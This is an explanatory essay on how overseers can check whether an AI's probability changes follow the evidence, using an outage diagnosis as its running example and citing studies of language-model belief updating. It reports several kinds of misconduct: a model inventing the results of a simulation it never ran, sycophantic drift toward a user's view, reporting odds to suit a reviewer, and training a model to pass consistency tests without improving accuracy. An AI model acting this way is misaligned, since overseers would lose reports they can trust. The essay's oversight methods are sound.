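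*From Prompts to Posteriors*, published in October 2026, tested newer models and found that their accuracy depends mostly on whether they use reasoning. Its main test uses made-up proteins, so no model can know the answers from training. The prompt gives the prior for each protein and the exact distribution of every measurement. The model then reads some results and gives the probability of each protein. Without reasoning, Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, Qwen-3.6-35B and two Gemma 4 models all failed to compute the right posterior.

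One of the paper's worked examples has four equally probable proteins and a single measurement. The correct posterior is 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for another. Gemma-4-31B without reasoning gave 0.643 and 0.357. It favoured the right protein, but by less than 2 to 1, when the measurement supported 29 to 1. The residual is a factor of about 16, far larger than in the outage, and it can't be due to a model revision because the prompt fixed all the assumptions. With reasoning on, the same model gave the correct posterior.

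In harder worlds, no formula gives the likelihoods, so they have to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right method, but with reasoning alone it described a simulation it couldn't run and made up the results. In one example, it gave a protein a probability of 0.85 when the correct value was 0.26. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation, and all its probabilities were within 1.5 percentage points of the correct values. An overseer who relies on an AI's calculation should therefore check the tool records to confirm that a program actually ran.

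The paper's version of Twenty Questions is closer to the outage because its likelihoods come from the model itself. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten answers. So it is reasonable to expect a capable AI that reasons before it answers to come close to 0.46 on a single log with recorded likelihoods. A large residual from such an AI needs explaining, while one from an AI that answers at once may just be an arithmetic error.

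A residual doesn't show that the answer is worse than the prediction. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a language model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian changes, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the final task than exact calculation from the model's own probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities were wrong. Pal and colleagues found the opposite for six of their seven models. The company's incident history is better evidence here than either study. If it supports the recorded likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3, the overseer has good reason to prefer 0.46.

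### Poor conditioning that looks like revision

People often neglect base rates, judging a case by the evidence in front of them and forgetting how common each explanation was beforehand. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in GPT-4o. Their system uses a language model to propose scientific hypotheses and test them on data, and it looks for results that change the model's beliefs. In an addition from February 2026, they started with the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, to which GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, the probability fell to 0.51, as if the model had started with no opinion.

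The researchers contrast this with an explicit update, which gave 0.74. They calculate that figure by pooling answers, without using likelihood ratios. They ask the model many times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the evidence, and count all the answers together with one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false". If all 30 answers before the evidence are "true" and 15 of the 30 answers after it are "true", the result is (1 + 30 + 15)/62, or 0.74.

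An overseer can't tell whether 0.74 is the right answer without likelihoods for the facts. If the facts on the two sides are equally strong and independent, their likelihood ratios cancel and the probability should stay at 0.96. If the facts are more like a survey, in which an even split is surprising when the hypothesis is true, the probability should fall. But a drop to 0.51 is what one would expect from an AI that had stopped taking its prior into account.

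A model can also depart from Bayes' rule by overstating or understating the combined weight of prior and evidence. Farmer and colleagues measured this with an exponent, α, that multiplies the log odds given by Bayes' rule. An α above 1 pushes probabilities further from 50%. Across GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and two older OpenAI models, the pooled estimate was 1.163 ± 0.084. Estimates ranged from 1.05 to 1.26 between sets of problems, and from 1.03 with a plain prompt to 1.26 with a prompt that scaled up the evidence. Over the same range of prompts, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.21. The researchers built the evidence scores themselves, from sources such as automatic checkers and retrieved documents, so an α above 1 may mean only that the models gave the evidence more weight than the scores did.

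The overseer can work out what each of these habits would have produced in the outage, given a prior of 0.30 and a likelihood ratio of 2:

| How the AI handles the log | Answer it would give | Factor still needed to reach 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions correctly | 0.46 | 3.0 |
| Ignores the prior | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Counts the log twice | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| Moves about half as far as it should (slope 0.48) | 0.37 | 4.3 |
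| Overstates prior and evidence together (α = 1.163) | 0.46 | 3.1 |

Overweighting the prior and the evidence equally can't explain the 0.72, because the correct posterior is below 0.5 and an exponent above 1 pushes it further down. But an AI that ignored its prior would have answered 0.67, and noise alone could raise that to 0.72. The AI could also have counted the log twice, for example by treating two lines that report the same error as independent. So the overseer can't yet conclude from a residual of ln 3 that the AI changed any of its assumptions.

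If the AI did ignore its prior, the change still isn't an evidence-driven update, because the log supports only 0.46. What the overseer does next depends on whether the cause was a flaw in conditioning or a revision. A flaw in conditioning will affect the AI's answers about everything, whereas a revision may affect only its answers about software updates.

### A stable bias or a one-off revision

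The easiest way to tell these explanations apart is to repeat the calculation for a few earlier outages, preferably ones where the explanations predict very different answers. Suppose that in an earlier outage the AI gave some cause a prior of 0.10 and then read a log with a likelihood ratio of 2. Correct conditioning gives 0.18, counting the log twice gives 0.31, and ignoring the prior gives 0.67. If the AI answered 0.20, it doesn't generally ignore its priors, so ignoring the prior becomes a weak explanation for the 0.72.

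A stable bias also applies across subjects. An AI that ignores priors will overrate every rare cause and underrate every common one. If it had given a disk fault a prior of 0.80 and then saw a log with a likelihood ratio of 2, it would lower its answer to 0.67 when it should raise it to 0.89. But an AI that has come to think worse of software updates will have positive residuals on questions about updates and small ones on questions about disks.

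Timing can also rule out a lifelong habit as the cause, if the residuals were close to zero until the engineer asked for a review of the release team and large from then on. The comparison should use answers from similar points in a conversation, since Farmer and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's exponent was often lower in later rounds of the same procedure. It should also use the same version of the AI, because a replacement introduced between two outages may handle evidence differently. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, compared three versions of Gemma-2 9B on recommending flights to a user with unknown tastes. The original agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant slightly more often than the one time in three expected by chance. A version trained on users' true choices agreed 69% of the time,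 and one trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed 84%.

The overseer can also give the AI its own recorded figures in a fresh branch and ask what they imply, with time to reason or a tool for running code. If it can't derive 0.46 from 0.30, 0.6 and 0.3, poor conditioning is a plausible cause of the residual. If it gets 0.46 easily but still answers 0.72 in the working conversation, it is probably using different figures there. Asking it to think longer about the original question is a weaker test, because more reasoning can push an answer further in the direction it already leaned.

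With only one change on record and no earlier cases, these checks may not show whether the change was a revision. If they don't, recording "residual of a factor of 3, cause unknown" is more accurate than calling it a revision.

### Beliefs without numbers

Many of an AI's conclusions, such as "the backup finished", "the disks were healthy" or "the release team followed its checklist", come without a probability. An overseer can't calculate a residual for these, but can check whether the AI follows the rules of AGM, the logical theory of belief change. These rules require the AI to accept the new information and keep every belief that the information doesn't affect.

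*AGM-Bench* tested seven language models against AGM's rules on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. The models nearly always accepted the new information and seldom ended up with contradictory beliefs. But they systematically changed more than they had to, and gave up beliefs unrelated to the new information. Over a series of changes, they also kept information that a later message had withdrawn. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single change better than ordinary chat models but got worse more quickly as changes accumulated.

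In the outage example, the overseer lists a dozen of the AI's conclusions before the log arrives and asks about each again afterwards. The log may show that the first errors came two minutes after the software update went live. The AI would then be justified in dropping its belief that the update had nothing to do with the outage. If it now also says that the release team skipped its checklist, that belief needs another source, because server errors don't show whether the team followed the checklist.

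The list is also useful when evidence is withdrawn. Suppose the engineer discovers that the server's clock was twenty minutes fast, so the errors began before the update went live. An AI that accepts the correction but still cites the two-minute gap has kept a belief that no longer has support. Since mistakes like this build up over a long conversation, the overseer should go through the list after each important message instead of waiting until the end.

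## Testing a long series of changes

Some set of likelihoods will always justify a single jump from 0.30 to 0.72. Hundreds of changes are more informative, because conditioning limits how answers can move on average, whatever the evidence was. Most of the tests below use only the AI's dated answers and, where available, the confirmed causes of the outages.

### The average of the next answers

Someone who conditions can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Suppose the AI gives a faulty update 0.30 and doesn't yet know whether the log contains a certain entry. By its own likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3, the entry has a probability of 0.39. The AI will move to 0.46 if it finds the entry and to 0.20 if it doesn't. Weighted by probability, the average of its next answers is

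0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.20 ≈ 0.30

The same is true of any hypothesis H and any list of possible findings E that covers every case without overlap:

sum of P(E) × P(H | E) = sum of P(H and E) = P(H)

Under the martingale property, the AI's expected next credence equals its present one. If the AI expected its credence to be 0.40 tomorrow, it would already have reason to hold 0.40 today.

These probabilities are the AI's own, so the property holds for any conditioner, however mistaken, as long as the average uses its own expectations of what it will find. An overseer averages over the logs that actually arrive, which can give a different result. If such entries appeared in 80% of outages instead of 39%, the AI's average next answer would be 0.41, even though it conditioned correctly every time. A test on real logs therefore checks both whether the AI conditions and whether it is roughly right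 about how often each kind of evidence appears.

### Movement and certainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the martingale property into a test that doesn't require knowing the likelihoods. The test compares movement with the reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a series of answers. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and zero at certainty. For a conditioner whose expectations are right, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so an AI's answers should move a lot on average only if its uncertainty falls a lot on average.

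The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single change from p to q,

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is movement minus reduction. On the right, 2p − 1 is fixed once the AI is at p, and p − q averages zero because the expected value of q is p. The difference therefore averages zero for each change and for any sum of changes. Excess movement is positive whenever an answer above 0.5 falls or an answer below 0.5 rises, so the test detects a tendency to move back towards 0.5.

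Suppose that over one night the AI answers 0.30, 0.72, 0.35 and 0.70. The movement is 0.42² + 0.37² + 0.35², or 0.436. The uncertainty is 0.21 at both the start and the end, so the reduction is zero.

Evidence sometimes conflicts, so even a good conditioner can have a night that looks this bad. If a series runs until the cause is known, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected movement over the whole series equals the starting uncertainty, 0.21. Since movement is never negative, it could reach 0.436 in up to 48% of series (0.21/0.436) without pushing the average above 0.21. Augenblick and Rabin also derive a tighter bound, which gives a conditioner starting at 0.30 less than a 5% chance of exceeding a total movement of about 2.5. Exceeding that would take 15 swings between 0.30 and 0.72.

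A single series can never show that an AI moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Suppose he has an even chance of avoiding one. Each day without a gaffe makes a win slightly more likely, so half the time a perfect conditioner will go from 0.50 to certainty in tiny steps, with almost no movement.

### Averaging over many series

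The remedy is to pool changes from many outages, which may have different priors and different kinds of evidence. The overseer subtracts the reduction from the movement for each change, averages the results over all n changes, and calculates

Z = √n × average excess / standard deviation of the excess

A conditioner with accurate expectations would rarely produce a Z above 2 or below −2. Suppose the company has 400 changes on record, with an average movement of 0.030, an average reduction of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Then Z is 20 × 0.010/0.08, or 2.5, and the AI's beliefs have moved 50% more than its gain in certainty warrants. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the calculation only when the total movement is at least 3, because many tiny changes can produce false alarms. The total in this example is 12. If the AI answered several questions about each outage, those answers all changed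 in response to the same log, so the calculation should treat them as a group.

Noise in the answers also counts as movement, so independent noise with variance σ² in each answer adds 2σ² to the average excess. For answers near 0.30, the noise measured earlier has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with identical wording, which adds about 0.002, and about 6 with changed wording, which adds about 0.007. The larger amount would explain most of the 0.010 excess in the example.

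Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people forecasting 291 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half. The forecasts of an algorithm that predicts baseball results moved about 7% too little.

The test can also catch errors that a calibration check misses. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Someone who judges by the latest signal alone can be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts will keep swinging back and forth without becoming more certain.

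### Swings without a gain in certainty

Augenblick and Rabin write several common errors as one rule with two weights:

new log odds = a × old log odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Conditioning sets both weights, a and b, to 1. An AI gives too little weight to its earlier conclusions when a is below 1, and too much weight to each new log when b is above 1. Both errors produce excess movement. In the researchers' simulation of 20 successive signals, each with a 75% chance of pointing to the truth, setting a to 0.85 produced 66% too much movement, while setting b to 1.15 produced only 16% too much.

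By the end of a long series, the forgetful AI is less certain than the evidence warrants, while the one that over-reads its logs is too certain. The overseer can tell these errors apart by comparing the final answers with the confirmed causes. If the swings coincide with changes of assignment rather than with new logs, neither error explains them well.

In a real outage, nobody knows exactly how large each change should have been. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks where a formula gives the right answer. The researchers showed 100 flips of a coin of unknown bias to seven open-weight language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and tracked the probability each model gave to heads on the next flip. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger ones were better at telling different coins apart but frequently overshot towards 0 or 1.

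How the evidence was divided into messages also mattered. For one small model, the average error was 26 percentage points when each message contained one flip and 15 when it contained ten. An overseer who compares two series should therefore check that the logs were divided into messages of similar size.

In another task, the models read 50 ratings by one user, worked out which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of a further item. Samanta and colleagues measured the share of probability that would have to move between options to turn a model's answer into the correct one. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, this share fell from 61% to 45% for the user's type but rose from 28% to 53% for the predicted rating. Some gap was inevitable because the reference calculation used fuller data than the models received, but that doesn't explain why the larger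 model did worse on ratings. An AI could likewise get better at naming the cause of an outage and worse at predicting whether a rollback will fix it, so the overseer should track its answers to more than one question.

Samanta and colleagues also had models judge social conflicts described on Reddit. The models rated the poster less likely to be at fault when a simulated poster told them the story in conversation than when they read the same facts passively. The bias was strongest early on, and the larger models reduced it as evidence accumulated. A bias that fades this way would be easy to miss in the final answers. None of the seven models is a current frontier system.

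### Drift towards earlier leanings

An AI can also keep moving in the direction it already leaned. The simplest check is to plot each change against the answer that preceded it and draw the best-fitting straight line:

change = slope × earlier answer + constant

If an AI changes its beliefs only by conditioning on evidence, the expected slope is zero. He et al. call the measured slope the Martingale Score. A positive score means high answers tend to rise relative to low ones.

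They calculated it for GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. The questions covered forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, given its reviews. The models received no new evidence while reasoning. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

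When the models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. With a score of 0.103, the gap between an answer of 0.20 and an answer of 0.80 grows by about 0.06 in a single step of reasoning, and it can keep growing. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference on average. Having two copies of a model debate removed any clear sign of the effect in forecasting, but debates about paper decisions often had larger scores than reasoning alone.

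A positive score isn't always a fault, because an AI whose first answers are too timid should move further in the direction it leans. In forecasting, the accuracy results are evidence against this explanation. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Set-ups with Martingale Scores near zero did slightly better than a forecaster who always answers 0.5, and those around 0.04 did slightly worse. This is a correlation across set-ups, and the researchers could not show the same link for paper decisions.

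Relying on a judge is a weakness of the method. GPT-4o was prompted to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so part of the slope may come from how it responds to one-sided arguments. Two people who rated some of the same reasoning mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but each covered only about 20 questions. With a live AI, the overseer can instead ask the AI itself for its probability before and after it reasons, in separate branches. If the answers drift towards earlier leanings when no log has arrived, the drift comes from the reasoning, not the evidence.

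### Steady forgetting

A forgetful AI loses confidence even when nothing relevant happens. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, describe this with a discount factor γ of at most 1. Before each new observation, the AI raises its old probabilities to the power γ and rescales them to add up to 1. With two hypotheses, this multiplies the log odds by γ, so γ acts like the weight a in Augenblick and Rabin's rule. If γ is 0.9, ten irrelevant messages lower the AI's probability from 0.72 to 0.58.

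Zhang and colleagues tested three small models, each in two versions. One task was a series of 100 rolls of a loaded die whose favoured face changed after the 50th roll. Another was a series of numbers whose average dropped from 2 to −2 at the same point. For each model, they found the γ that brought the discounted reasoner's predictions closest to the model's own. This γ was clearly below 1 every time, and lower in the versions trained to follow instructions.

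Forgetting makes sense when the world changes, as the die did. The company's failure rates may change from month to month, so older incidents should perhaps count for less. But the cause of last night's outage is fixed, and a log about it shouldn't count for less because ten other messages have arrived since. A γ below 1 also may not mean that the model forgot steadily, since a model that remembered everything until the die changed and then started afresh could produce the same result. Fitting γ to the first 50 rolls alone would help to distinguish steady forgetting from a single reset.

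### A single break

With steady forgetting, changes in belief follow the same rule throughout the series. If the model is revised on a particular day, such as the day the engineer ordered a review of the release team, the changes follow one rule before that day and another after it. The rule would also change partway through the series for Ortoleva's reasoner, which replaces its prior after sufficiently improbable news.

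To test for one, the overseer needs a suspected date and a fair number of outages on either side, say 20 before and 20 after:

1. For each outage, take the prior and the likelihood ratio from the company's incident history, and record the AI's answer after it read the log.
2. Fit one rule to all 40 answers: log odds of the answer = a × prior log odds + b × log likelihood ratio + c. The constant c is zero for a conditioner.
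3. Add up the squared errors of this rule. Call the total S₁.
4. Fit the rule separately to the outages before and after the date, and add up the squared errors again. Call this total S₂.
5. Calculate how much the second rule helps, allowing for its three extra weights.

Two rules always fit at least as well as one, so the overseer has to ask whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. With 40 answers and six weights in all, the standard comparison is

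F = [(S₁ − S₂)/3] / [S₂/34]

If S₁ is 7.4 and S₂ is 2.5, F is about 22. If there were no break and the errors were independent and roughly normal, F would exceed 2.9 about one time in twenty.

The fitted weights suggest what changed. Suppose a and b stay near 1, but c rises from 0 to 0.70. The AI now puts the odds of a faulty update about twice as high in every outage, as it would if it had raised a typical prior from 0.30 to 0.46. A change in b would suggest that the AI reads logs differently, although b and c are hard to separate if nearly all the logs point to the update. The priors in step 1 have to come from the incident history. If the overseer used the AI's own stated priors, an AI that had raised them all would seem to be following its old rule.

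The overseer should choose the date from the records, not by searching the answers for the largest break. If the records contain no likely date, the overseer can shuffle the order of the outages a thousand times, find the best date in each shuffled series, and count how often F is at least as high as in the real series. The overseer should also check whether the provider replaced the AI's version around that time. A real break may be an improvement. For example, if the release team's work got worse that month, the confirmed causes of later outages will support the higher constant.

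### What a series can hide

The way the overseer selects questions can create a false pattern. Suppose the overseer studies only outages that turned out to be caused by faulty updates. The log entry appears in 60% of those, so even a perfect conditioner who starts at 0.30 will average 0.36 after reading the log. Similarly, an overseer who keeps only the nights when the AI changed its mind will find too much movement. The overseer should decide which questions to include before seeing the answers.

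The movement test works even when the cause is never confirmed, because it accounts for the uncertainty remaining at the last answer. Adding the outcome as a final answer of 0 or 1 can change the result, and it can expose an AI that was confidently wrong. In the data on human forecasters, the excess was 32% without the outcomes and 20% with them. But if the company confirms a cause only when the evidence is clear, the resolved outages do not represent the rest.

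Some errors cancel out or escape the movement test. An AI that overreacts early in an outage and underreacts later may have an average excess of zero, so it helps to examine the early and late changes separately. A change that starts at 0.5 always has zero excess, so an AI could go from 0.50 to 0.75 every time and pass. The plain average of the changes would reveal this. An AI that ignores every log and always answers 0.30 also passes, unless the overseer includes the outcomes and finds that 0.30 is the wrong rate.

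Tests that use only an AI's own expectations are even weaker, because a wrong model can satisfy them perfectly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small language models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with the earlier answers left in the context. With no outside evidence, the average probabilities should have stayed level, but for Llama-3.1-8B they drifted for about five answers and then settled. An overseer who repeats a question in one conversation should expect some drift from the repetition alone, which is another reason to use branches.

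On a set of common-sense questions, the answers Llama settled on after answering repeatedly were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it was asked once in the usual way. Starting the sequence with five separately generated answers reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%. Kim and colleagues also trained much of the drift away, but they warn that this stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are true. A developer could therefore train an AI to pass such a test without making its answers more accurate.

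## Varying the evidence and the framing separately

The AI received both a log and a new assignment between its two answers. A log with a likelihood ratio of 2 explains only part of the change from 0.30 to 0.72, but that doesn't prove the assignment caused the rest. An overseer who can rerun the AI can test whether it did by giving the AI the log without the assignment and the assignment without the log.

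### The two-by-two experiment

The overseer cuts off the saved conversation just before the log and makes four branches. One branch gets neither the log nor the assignment, one gets only the log, one gets only the assignment, and one gets both. The overseer then asks each branch the original question in the same words.

Suppose the AI answers 0.30 with neither, 0.46 with only the log, and 0.72 with both. The answer with only the assignment then shows how the new framing worked. Here are two possible outcomes:

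| | Without the log | With the log | Effect of the log on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old framing | 0.30 | 0.46 | × 2 |
| New framing, outcome A | 0.56 | 0.72 | × 2 |
| New framing, outcome B | 0.30 | 0.72 | × 6 |

In outcome A, the assignment alone triples the odds, from 3/7 to 9/7. The log then doubles them, as it did under the old framing. The AI reads the log the same way but starts from a higher prior. In outcome B, the assignment alone leaves the odds unchanged, but it changes the likelihoods, so the AI treats the log as much stronger evidence.

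The difference between the log's two effects is called the interaction:

interaction = (log odds with both − log odds with only the assignment) − (log odds with only the log − log odds with neither)

In outcome A this is ln 2 − ln 2, or zero, so the two effects add in log odds. In outcome B it is ln 6 − ln 2, or about 1.10. Mixed results are also possible, for instance if the assignment alone moves the AI to 0.40.

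The calculation needs log odds because percentage points can show an interaction where there is none. If the AI starts at a probability of 0.90, doubling the odds raises it to 0.947 and tripling them raises it to 0.964. Adding both gains to 0.90 would give a probability above 1, but doubling and then tripling the odds gives 0.982.

The branch with only the log also helps show whether the residual comes from the assignment or from the AI ignoring its prior. An AI that ignores its prior would report 0.67 in that branch, not 0.46, leaving little of the residual for the assignment to explain. If the AI reports 0.72 when given only the assignment, the log added nothing under the new framing, however often the AI cites it.

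The interaction combines four noisy answers, so its standard deviation is 0.28, twice the 0.14 measured earlier for identical wording. This puts the noise floor at a factor of about 1.75. Averaging five runs of each branch lowers it to about 1.3.

Outcome A could also come from an AI that reports higher odds to suit a reviewer but doesn't rely on them, because it would give the same four answers. Further questions are needed to tell whether the AI's prior changed or only its reporting did.

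### Removing, replacing and reordering the evidence

A branch without the log is also shorter, and length alone can affect the model's answer. The overseer can fill the gap with an irrelevant passage of equal length. Li and colleagues did this in one of their coin experiments, using a short description of a town library. In Qwen3.8-27B, that passage reduced the influence of an earlier record of sixteen tosses by about a fifth.

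Leaving the log out of a branch shows how the log affected the AI's answer. Telling the AI in the original conversation that the log came from the wrong server tests whether the AI can undo that effect. In outcome A, it should go back to 0.56, though it may have good reason to stay higher. The instructions in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) distinguish withdrawing the support for an answer from showing that the answer is wrong. If a technician has separately found a bug in the software update, the AI can disregard the log and still have reason to blame the update. The overseer should therefore list the remaining evidence before deciding what the answer ought to be.

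Language models often fail to revise their beliefs correctly when a fact is retracted. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark of puzzles in which a program can work out exactly which hypotheses remain possible after each message. In one puzzle, the model uses instrument readings to find the fault in a simple circuit. In the other, it works out which rules fit a series of number triples. When a message corrected earlier evidence, Qwen3.5-9B failed to reach the right set of hypotheses in 60% of the rule puzzles and 63% of the circuit puzzles. When the new evidence was redundant, it failed to keep the right set in 47% of the rule puzzles and 43% of the circuit puzzles. The scoring is strict, since a case counts as a failure if any of three runs goes wrong.

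Failures became more common as more messages separated the faulty evidence from its correction. Hypotheses that the correction should have brought back often stayed near the bottom of the model's ranking. So after withdrawing the log, the overseer should ask about the disk fault as well as the faulty update, because the AI may have become less confident in the update without restoring its confidence in the disk fault.

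The order of independent evidence shouldn't matter, so the overseer can put the assignment before the log, or swap two logs, and compare the answers. Li and colleagues gave three small models a list of 100 coin flips with different shares of heads in each half. All three followed the later half much more closely than the earlier, which would be a mistake when diagnosing an outage whose cause doesn't change. The overseer should keep the timestamps when reordering logs, since they are part of the evidence.

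Layout also affects how much a model updates. When sixteen new tosses appeared on their own line after a record of 64, Llama-3.1-8B's next prediction responded to them nearly twice as strongly as an ideal reasoner's would, but it did not respond to them when they continued the old line. Line breaks and message boundaries therefore have to match across the branches.

### How far the change spreads

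A changed belief about the cause should change the AI's answers to some other questions and leave the rest alone. Which ones change depends on what happened:

| Question | Prior changed | Likelihoods changed | Only the report changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rolling back the software update restore the service? | More likely | More likely | No change |
| Did a faulty update cause last month's outage, for which no logs survive? | More likely | No change | Depends on whether this question also seems to call for a culprit |
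| How strongly would an entry like this count in another outage? | No change | More strongly | No change |

The overseer can work out how large the first effect should be. Suppose the AI thinks a rollback has a 90% chance of restoring the service if the software update caused the problem and a 10% chance if it didn't. If the AI's credence that the update is the cause is 0.30, the chance that a rollback works is 0.34. If its credence is 0.72, the chance is 0.68. If the AI reports 0.72 but still gives the rollback a 0.34 chance of working, it isn't relying on the credence it reported.

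The list should include a few questions unrelated to either the log or the assignment, such as whether last night's backup finished. If those answers change too, the AI may have become more pessimistic about everything, or the longer context may have made its answers less stable.

### Changes that build up over a long context

Framing can also accumulate without anyone changing the task. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked language models for their views, then asked again after giving them a task. In some tests, two models argued for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and about requests that one would grant and the other refuse. Afterwards, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade with facts, the rate for GPT-5 was 72.7%.

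Other tests involved no attempt to persuade. Six models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Reading changed between 6.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 27.2% (Grok 4) of a model's answers. Web research on the same topics changed only 1.7% to 10.8%, possibly because the research software gave the models short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

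These figures alone don't show that the models did anything wrong, since the arguments in a book or from an opponent may be good. To separate information from framing, Geng and colleagues ran a version of the removal test. They found the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question and replaced them with a placeholder. If those sentences had caused the change, masking more of them should have reduced it. But after conservative texts, Grok 4's shift was 86.7% with ten sentences masked and 90.0% with 200 masked. After progressive texts, it fell from 73.3% to 53.4%. With more masking, DeepSeek-V3.1's shift fell for conservative texts and rose for progressive ones.

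The researchers conclude that a text's broad framing matters more than its specific information. They may be right, but the evidence is thin because the test used six texts and ten questions, and because a passage can support a conclusion without resembling the survey question. Running the test with an unrelated book of the same length would help to show how many answers change through length or noise alone.

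The study also tested whether changes in models' stated positions extended to their actions, by having them choose between tools whose use implied a position. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its actions less often than its statements (40.6% versus 54.7%), while Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions more often than its statements (40.0% versus 24.9%). In the persuasion tests, stated positions changed within the first few rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation continued. An overseer who asks about the rollback right after the new assignment should therefore ask again later.

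### Following a belief with new evidence

Equal answers can differ in weight, the number of new observations a belief is worth. To measure weight separately from a belief's content, which is its current prediction, Li and colleagues used a coin whose chance of heads is fixed but unknown. The model first acquires a belief about the coin, then sees m new tosses, and then predicts again. The researchers varied the share of heads in the old material (π) and in the new tosses (κ), and fitted

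new prediction = c + a × π + S × κ

Here a shows how much the old belief still counts and S how much the new tosses count. The weight is

w = m × a/S

An ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones has an a of 0.78 and an S of 0.195, so w is 16 × 0.78 / 0.195, or 64. If a model's answers are all too conservative, a and S shrink by the same factor and w doesn't change.

The researchers created beliefs by six routes:

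- a full record of the tosses
- a summary giving the counts of heads and tails
- a report of the chance of heads, from a source with a stated track record
- an instruction to assume a particular chance
- steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations
- copying activations from a long record into a short one.

They tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, but could use the last two routes with only some of them. The weights ranged from 20 to 53 for a record of 64 tosses and from 9 to 151 for a summary, and were no closer to 64 in the largest models than in the smallest.

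A more direct comparison used pairs of beliefs, one from a record and one from a summary, whose predictions differed by at most two percentage points. After the same sixteen tosses, the summary belief moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record belief in four of six models. In a fifth, the record belief moved 2.5 times as far as the summary belief, and in the sixth, the two moved by similar amounts.

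The wording of the question also changed how much weight Llama-3.1-8B gave to a reported chance of heads, even though both wordings have the same correct answer. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the model kept to the reported chance whatever tosses followed, but it treated the same report as worth 54 observations when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

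Li and colleagues argue that these models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and recover its weight each time from the text they re-read. Results from three of the models when they reasoned before answering support this explanation. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new tosses and calculated from the total. The 64 observations then had the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either form. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that affected the result, its answer followed the wrong count in 179 of 183 cases.

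The newest commercial models did better. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighted both the record and the summary at 58 to 66. GPT-6 Sol weighted the record at 67 to 72 but the summary at only 39 to 49. Claude reasoned before nearly every answer, so its result may also come from written counts.

This matters whenever a company sets an AI's beliefs with a summary or a standing instruction. Suppose a memory file says that faulty updates caused 30% of the last 64 outages, and then faulty updates cause six of the next ten. An AI that gives the summary its proper weight moves its estimate from 0.30 to 0.34. One that treats the summary as if it covered 9 outages moves to 0.46, and one that treats it as if it covered 151 moves only to 0.32. All three would have answered 0.30 before the new outages, so checking that answer would not have shown how much weight each gave the summary. It is safer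 to keep the counts in the file, have the AI calculate with them, and test it on a few invented outages before relying on it.

The cause of a single outage isn't a rate, so it needs a different version of the test. Two AIs that both assign a probability of 0.72 to a faulty update and agree on the likelihoods should respond equally to the next clue, however they reached 0.72. A clue that is half as probable after a faulty update as after another failure should lower both to 0.56. If the AI stays at 0.72 when acting as a reviewer, it may be treating the role as an instruction about what to conclude. None of the models that Li and colleagues tested revised an instructed probability when asked how many heads to expect.

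### When the user has an opinion

A new role is only indirect evidence of what the user may want to hear. Users often make it explicit, for instance by telling the AI that they believe the software update caused the outage. An AI that agrees with a user more than the evidence warrants is sycophantic. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models track their users' changing views, distinguishes belief revision in response to external evidence from sycophantic drift, which occurs without new information. A change that follows a user's opinion is hard to classify this way because the opinion may contain information.

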